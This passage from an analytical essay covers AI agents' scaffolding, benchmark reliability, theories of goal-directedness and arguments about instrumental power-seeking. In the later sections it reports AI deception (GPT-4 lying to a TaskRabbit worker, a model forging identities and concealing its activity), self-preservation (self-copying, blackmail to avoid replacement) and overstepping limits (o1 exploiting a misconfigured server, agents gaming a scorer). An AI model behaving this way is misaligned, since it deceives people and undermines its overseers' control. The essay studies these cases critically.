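7. The website answers that the £64 fare has sold out. The scaffold adds this message, and the model writes a new search. It finds a train at half past seven for £71, which makes £141, and the woman approves again.
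8. After the website confirms the booking, the model writes a command to update the calendar, and then a message to the woman with no command in it. The scaffold shows her the message and ends the loop.

The scaffold does the job of McCarthy's obeying routine, but it also supplies several other things that the agent needs:

| What acting requires | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
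| An objective | A return trip for under £150 | The woman and the developer supply it, the scaffold passes it on, and the model fills in what they left unsaid |
| A picture of the situation | Her meeting, the trains, the fares | The scaffold fetches the information and the model interprets it |
| Options | Different trains, or asking her to raise the limit | The model generates them, within what the scaffold's tools allow |
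| A model of effects | Buying this ticket uses up £64 | Mostly the model, from its training |
| A choice | The seven o'clock train | The model, though the scaffold can require a person's approval |
| A means of carrying it out | Access to the website and her card | The scaffold and the permissions people give it |
| Feedback | "Sold out" | The scaffold returns it, and the model has to recognise what it means |
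| Memory | Which trains it has already tried | The scaffold keeps the record and the model uses it |

The system also needs memory. The model's weights contain general knowledge, such as the fact that Edinburgh is in Scotland, but they don't change while it books the trip. At each step, the scaffold therefore has to give the model whatever it has learnt about this trip so far.

The table also shows why people disagree about what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes the result. Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. An ordinary program that always checks the calendar, searches for tickets and buys the cheapest might meet OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's even if it used a language model to write the confirmation email.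 Neither definition covers whether an agent's goals are its own.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Lawsen's point about the Tower of Hanoi, that small errors add up, applies to any long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never repairs them, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it makes a tenth as many errors and completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. This small improvement in each step increases the length of task that it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

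Real agents break both assumptions. The agent in the example recovered when the fare sold out. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors does as well on a 100-step task as one that errs on 0.1 per cent and repairs none. But it can't repair every error, and some, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong weekend, are hard to undo.

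Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the date at the start will get many later steps wrong, while one that reads it correctly may get everything right. When errors are concentrated in a few attempts, more attempts succeed than the formula predicts from the average error rate.

Companies' own tests suggest that reliability is still a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the agent can fill in online forms and organise a calendar, and it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the agent's successor, released on 17 November, which answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This figure is more informative than an average because someone who delegates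 a task usually needs it to work the first time.

### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for 40 hours or that people can leave it unsupervised for a week.

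*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, which METR updated on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

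A model can have a long time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate but a short one at a higher rate. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

In May, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update adds much longer tasks. Even so, METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

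The type of task matters as well as its length. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, where reinforcement learning is harder to use. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that charts such as METR's badly overstate what agents can do at work. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. He reports that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents completed with 80 per cent success inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to treat the chart as a forecast of what agents will do in an office. It doesn't show that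 METR measured its tasks wrongly, and Naam acknowledges that METR knows about the gap and is working on it.

### Games without instructions

The woman in London told her agent what she wanted. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can work out the goal for itself. The agent isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. It has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People with no training have solved every game.

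The best scores rose quickly in 2026:

| Month | Model | Test harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which also explains the scoring. The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a skilled first-time player:

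score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that finishes a level in 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1 per cent, so a low score can mean slow success as well as failure. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

A test harness is the software that a tester puts around a model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined how this harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

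OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth. The Provider Adapter harness gives GPT-6 Astra the same kind of help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which was well above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On these games, better memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did.

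TNW also objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

Some scaffolds do more than store an agent's earlier reasoning. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a scaffold that people had built by hand, scored 97.1 per cent on a game they knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so much of the intelligence came from the people. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out scaffolds that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This distinction is sensible, because an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning still has to discover the rules and the goal.

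ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra worked out for itself what the actions in each game did. Shakey's designers had to write lists of what each action changes. Astra wrote down objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote programs to search for routes through a maze and to compare its predictions with what happened.

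It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The goal an agent finds in such a game was put there by the designers, whereas a person who asks for "a nice weekend away" may not have decided yet what would count as one.

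## Do today's AI agents have goals, and whose are they?

An agent's assigned goal comes from people, whether it is playing an ARC-AGI-3 game or booking a train. But observers can agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether the agent itself had a goal.

### Four views of what it takes to have a goal

The agent that booked the trip to Edinburgh rejected a fare that was too high and searched again when another sold out. On the functional view, it had the goal of getting the woman there and back for under £150 if that goal explains its behaviour well. This view comes from Daniel Dennett, who thought we can often predict a system best by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. List quotes his claim that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

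List likes the method but thinks the definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats successful prediction as evidence that a system really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also asks whether the system's internal states make a difference to what it does. If the booking agent would have kept looking for cheaper trains with a limit of £120, and would again have rejected expensive ones with the same limit on another weekend, then its representation of the limit helps to control its actions.

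The origination view is more demanding. An essay in Social Europe defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the booking agent is only a sophisticated instrument, because the woman chose the trip. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, similarly argues that people set an AI system's "intentions" from outside, and that a chatbot's answers vary because its developers built in some randomness.

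Some philosophers go further and tie agency to life. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes "enactivist" accounts, on which an agent must maintain itself as a separate individual, have standards that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that language models are not agents.

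The refusal test is harder to use than it looks. A few of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face refused to take part and called it unethical. The Social Europe essay attributes this to statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That may be right, but then a refusal isn't enough to pass the test, and an observer must already know whether it came from the system's own values. The essay also says that real agents would have tried to break out to be free, which assumes that any system with its own goals would want freedom. A system whose own goal was to do well on tests might have behaved exactly as these agents did.

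Another view ties wanting to consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." An essay in The Hinternet argues that whether an AI system is conscious, and whether it really wants things, affects what we should expect it to do. It adds that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if machines will become conscious.

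Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Stockfish, at least, because people can predict that it will try to win without knowing whether it is conscious. People also predict what companies will do from what they are trying to achieve. Fourie reports that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez distinguishes the intrinsic intentions of people, who have conscious minds, from the "as-if" intentions of groups. A company's as-if intentions are still a good guide to whether it will close a factory. Consciousness would matter for prediction if conscious systems behaved differently, for example because they suffered and tried to stop suffering, but observers could then look for that difference in behaviour.

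On the role-play view, a language model plays characters, and the goals belong to the characters. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed this in *Nature*, and Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop it in an essay for *The Economist*. They say that a model may decide what to do by telling itself a story about what a helpful AI assistant would do. If the assistant in the story wants to book a train, the model may want that no more than an actor playing Hamlet wants revenge. Because the training text contains many kinds of stories, a model can also switch characters, as when an agent that had dropped out of the Hugging Face attack rejoined after another agent told it to "GO".

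An actor playing a poisoner uses coloured water, but when a language model plays a character, the scaffold carries out the character's commands, so the character's goals can lead to real damage. The role-play view can be tested, because it predicts that the goals should change when the story changes, whereas a system with a lasting goal of its own would keep pursuing it.

### A mouse and some cheese

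In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their example, a piece of cheese is placed at random to the left or right of a mouse, which can tell where it is. They measure how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by supposing that it is after the cheese than by guessing at random.

The calculation has four steps:

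1. List what the mouse observes, the options it has (left and right) and the outcome it might be pursuing (getting the cheese).
2. Give each outcome a value U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Predict what a mouse with this goal would do at each level of success. Each prediction should be as random as that level of success allows, so that it doesn't assume anything else about the mouse. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is why this is called *maximum-entropy* goal-directedness, or MEG.
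4. Find the prediction that best fits the actual mouse, and compare its accuracy with that of random guessing.

For a single choice, the predicted probability of option d is

P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

Here U(d) is the value the mouse can expect from option d, and the sum covers all the options. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the better option becomes more likely. The score is

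MEG = average of [log₂ P(d) − log₂(1/n)]

We average over the choices the mouse actually makes, n is the number of options, and we choose the β that gives the highest score. We use base-2 logarithms, so the score is in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 9 times in 10. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, so

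MEG = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that finds the cheese 8 times in 10 scores 0.28, and one that always finds it scores 1, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's moves just as well. No system can score above 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

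When an agent's goal is unknown, a program can search many possible sets of values for the one that best fits the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a simulated agent on a grid with a cliff along one edge. They rewarded the agent for reaching a target area, which they enlarged from one square to four. The larger target was easier to reach, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, and the score for that goal fell. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went for the nearest target squares. That was its behavioural goal, although its assigned goal was to reach any target square.

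The measure doesn't always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. If the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through the cheese, the mouse will score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. So a high score doesn't show that a system pursues an outcome for its own sake.

If researchers treat the text a language model writes as the outcome, any model that always writes the same text can get a perfect score, because we can suppose that it values that text above all others. Researchers therefore need to choose an outcome outside the text, such as whether the woman ends up with a ticket. They also need to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, which may take too much computation when the environment is complicated.

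### Does the goal depend on who is looking?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection is that there are many ways to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Someone has to pick one of these descriptions before calculating a goal-directedness score. They conclude that the score shows how well a particular model fits the mouse, not how goal-directed the mouse is.

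MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they say their score measures the *evidence* that the chosen variables provide. But a measurement that depends on a choice can still have a right answer once the choice is made. For example, a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground.

Different descriptions of a goal also predict different behaviour in new situations. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" predicted the same moves until the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The agent then often ran past the coin to the end. Similarly, offering the mouse yellow plastic would test whether it is after cheese or just something yellow. No series of tests can rule out every other description, but that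 is true of scientific explanations in general. List points out that we take the success of explanations involving gravity as evidence that gravity is real.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a stronger objection, which is that goals are harder to infer in groups. When two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing. To work out what it wants, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for anyone studying hundreds of AI agents that exchange messages.

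They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything over a series of steps, so this result has little bearing on agents. The experiment that replaced Texas with California inside a language model suggests a better approach. Researchers could look for a state that seems to represent an agent's goal, change it, and check whether the agent starts to pursue something else.

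### Having an ability and using it

A mouse with a blocked nose would move at random and score 0, however much it wanted the cheese. The score therefore mixes up how capable a system is with how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's results with the best results its abilities would allow:

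goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Their tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by up to about 10 per cent, so taking several was better. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured just as carefully during the larger task.

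Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model could reach 17 given how well it can measure, and it actually reaches 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, each action had a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a random one, and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

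Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

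The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. But Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, so a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing another goal. The tests took place in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their actions. The agents of late 2026 may well behave differently.

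### Do a system's mistakes point the same way?

If a system consistently pursues a goal that nobody intended, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results spread around their average. *Incoherence* here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

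Suppose someone sets two thermostats to 20 degrees. One hangs over a radiator and keeps the room at 16 every day. Its average squared error is 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other has a loose wire and produces 16 degrees one day and 24 the next. Its average squared error is also 16, but its average temperature is right, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. The first thermostat behaves as if its target were 16 degrees, while the second is unreliable.

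Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This is partly because hard questions take more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

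In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, or combining several of their answers, made their errors more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when very capable systems fail, the results will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements only weakly support this, because incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when the system becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

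Mistakes are also only indirect evidence of goals. A chess player who wants to win can lose in many different ways, and a child who always forgets to carry the one is not trying to get the wrong total. To find out what a system is pursuing, researchers would have to check whether its different actions keep leading to the same outcome.

### How much of the goal did the experimenters supply?

The best-known stories about AI systems with aims of their own come from staged tests. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told this story as proof that AI can manipulate people.

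Nautilus compared his version with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a captcha-solving service, and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could.

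So people supplied the goal, the plan and some of the memory, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. Nautilus explains the lie as plausible text, since poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman to need help with captchas. But the lie also kept the worker on the job, which the truth might not have done. According to OpenAI's report, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Hiding this was an instrumental goal that served the assigned one, although the false name was a strong hint to hide it.

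Newer models need less help. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute chose the goal, but Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was then unreleased, supplied much more of the plan. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

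An agent's single-mindedness can also come from the experimenters' instructions. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". He told Nautilus that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report. Nautilus points to transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research, in which the researchers told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". The model then learned from an email that the company no longer had this aim and was replacing it for that reason. The email also explained how the model might copy itself. We can explain what the model did by instructions like these, without assuming that it wanted to survive.

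The results of *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, are harder to explain this way. Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he called off the replacement. Some did this even when being replaced would not have interfered with the goal in their instructions.

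Critics complained that the scenario made blackmail the obvious next step. Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited the models' options and placed the important facts close together. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when the model wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the model was not just giving the testers what they seemed to want, though a model's written account of its thinking can be wrong.

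Farrell and Shalizi report that Anthropic traced the blackmail to online writing in which AI systems are villains that try to preserve themselves. If Anthropic is right, the models picked up the goal of staying in operation from characters that people had invented, without anyone assigning it to them. The role-play view would lead us to expect this. A real inbox could prompt a model to act out the same story, so the experiment is useful evidence even though Anthropic staged it, but it can't show how often that would happen.

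### Does training for success produce wanting?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason to expect AI systems to behave as if they want things. Developers train these systems to succeed at difficult tasks. A system is more likely to succeed if it keeps track of the outcome, looks for ways around obstacles and doesn't give up easily, so training strengthens those habits. This argument is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the system to be conscious, though the rest of their case might.

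There is good evidence for a modest version of this claim. When OpenAI tested o1 in 2024, the server that the model was supposed to break into during one hacking exercise failed to start. The model explored the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the secret text the model was looking for. GPT-4 had needed people to remind it of its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were even more persistent, and Social Europe reports that training had already reinforced their hacking and coordination.

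Other evidence shows that this doesn't happen automatically. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested had been trained extensively, yet most didn't use their full abilities to stack a few blocks. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, inconsistent errors came to dominate because systematic errors shrank faster as size increased. The networks' ability to pursue the right target therefore improved faster than their ability to pursue it steadily.

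Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the models in the block tests needed more of the right training. Researchers could check this by giving the block tasks to versions of the same model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the versions with more reinforcement learning should take more measurements.

Their wider argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, depends on more than persistence. Stockfish tries to win every game it plays, but it has no preferences about anything outside chess. An agent that works hard to book a train may later work just as hard to cancel it. To show that a system has a lasting goal, someone would have to find an outcome that it pursues across many different assignments and roles without being asked.

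The best candidate so far for a goal that agents hold across tasks is a high score, because reinforcement learning rewards high scores whatever the task. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to find out how a scorer would judge their work, which is different from doing the work as instructed. If a system pursued high scores everywhere, its developers would have strengthened that goal without meaning to assign it. On the origination view, the goal would still not be the system's own, but it would be more useful for predicting what the system will do than the goal its user had typed in.

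## Would a system that reasons well about means seek power?

An agent can't get a high score, book a train or make paperclips if someone switches it off first. Some researchers therefore expect capable AI systems to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their final goals are, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

### From a goal to a subgoal

Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his opening example, a chess-playing robot that "will resist being turned off", break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot does this without being programmed to, because it works out that it will win more games if it stays on and has more computing power. Omohundro also lists drives to improve oneself and to protect one's goals from change. He described the drives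 as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom's version of the argument appears in the same 2012 paper as his orthogonality thesis. He claims that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

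The umbrella-fetching robot's planner made "robot in hall" a subgoal. If the planner is also given the facts that the robot must be switched on to carry anything and that someone may switch it off on the way, the same reasoning makes "stay on" a subgoal too. This takes only a goal and some means–end reasoning, and the robot doesn't have to be conscious or afraid of dying.

### The drive to dominate

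The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun object that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. Our ancestors competed for status in groups, and natural selection favoured those who competed well. A machine has no such history, so we shouldn't expect it to want to dominate anyone, however clever it is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both men in discussing whether fears of power-seeking AI come from attributing human traits to machines.

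Pinker and LeCun are probably right about where the human taste for dominance comes from, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that machines share it. Omohundro's robot needs no such taste to take over other computers, because doing so helps it win at chess. Their objection does work against the claim that intelligence by itself makes a machine want to rule. It also points to a real difference between seeking power for its own sake and seeking it as a means. An agent that seeks power only as a means has no reason to seek more than its goal requires, but for some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, more power is always useful.

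### Three outcomes against one

Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. To see the idea behind their theorem, suppose an agent has to choose between two acts. One switches it off, which leads to a single outcome, A. The other keeps it running and lets it choose later between three outcomes, B, C and D.

We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw its values for the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. Staying on is the better act whenever that outcome is B, C or D, so

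P(staying on is best) = 3/4

If staying on left k outcomes open, the probability would be k/(k + 1), which is about 99.9 per cent for a thousand outcomes.

The theorem itself uses a count instead of a random draw. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for environments that an agent moves through step by step. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive can still lead to thousands of situations. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid the ghosts under most ways of assigning rewards, even if those rewards have nothing to do with the game's score.

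Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a position's power by averaging how well an agent could do from there across the goals it might have. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position with only one possible outcome has a power of 1/2, a choice of two outcomes gives 2/3, and a choice of three gives 3/4. By this definition, the agent that stays on is seeking power, even though it hasn't taken anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

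### What the count assumes

The figure of three in four assumes that every way of assigning values to outcomes is equally likely, but engineers don't choose goals at random. If they managed to train an agent to value being off most whenever someone asks it to switch off, the probability that it would prefer to stay on when asked would be 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. Their theorems also assume an agent that always acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do.

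The figure also assumes that the agent values B, C and D independently. If they differ only in something the agent doesn't care about, such as the colour of the walls, it values them equally and the probability falls to 1/2.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states, going there would be the best act nine times in twelve by the same arithmetic. Engineers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same. But then counting the outcomes on each side is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

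Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values tells us much about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the swapped values unlikely, so his decency isn't luck. He thinks the same could be true of a well-trained machine. That depends on how well the training works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

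### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the step between the two parts of Bostrom's thesis, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather have the time. Likewise, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

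Gallow examines what rationality alone would make an agent do by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, with no choices to follow, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, because any set of desires she might have is as likely as its mirror image, which reverses her preference. In the mirror image, everything she values more than average is below average by the same amount.

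This is consistent with the result of three in four because Turner's agent gets to choose again later. If a lottery decided whether staying on led to B, C or D, the agent would prefer staying on only half the time.

Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices:

- She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later.
- She tends to keep her present desires.
- When she has more than two options, she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less likely to come out best. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

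He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such. Survival may coincide with having more choices later, as it does in the example with four outcomes, but it doesn't have to. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Clark replies that some goals take time, and that an agent is less likely to achieve such a goal if it is switched off before it finishes, whatever the distribution of goals. He is right about those goals, but he concedes that his argument establishes only an incentive to avoid being switched off and can't predict whether the agent will act on it, because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is compared with everything else the agent cares about.

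Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't irrationally failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. This is convincing when a goal lapses, but less so when someone offers to rewrite a paperclip maximiser's goal next week. The machine has to respond while its goal is still to make paperclips, and it can predict that accepting will mean fewer of them.

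### Tarsney on absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, where a result may be a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of a given outcome. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

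On this account, survival is a convergent goal, provided that an agent that stays on can, by doing nothing, get whatever would have happened without it. Gallow can't assume this, because his framework allows Sia to care whether she is off or just idle. Being off is then an outcome she can't get by staying on.

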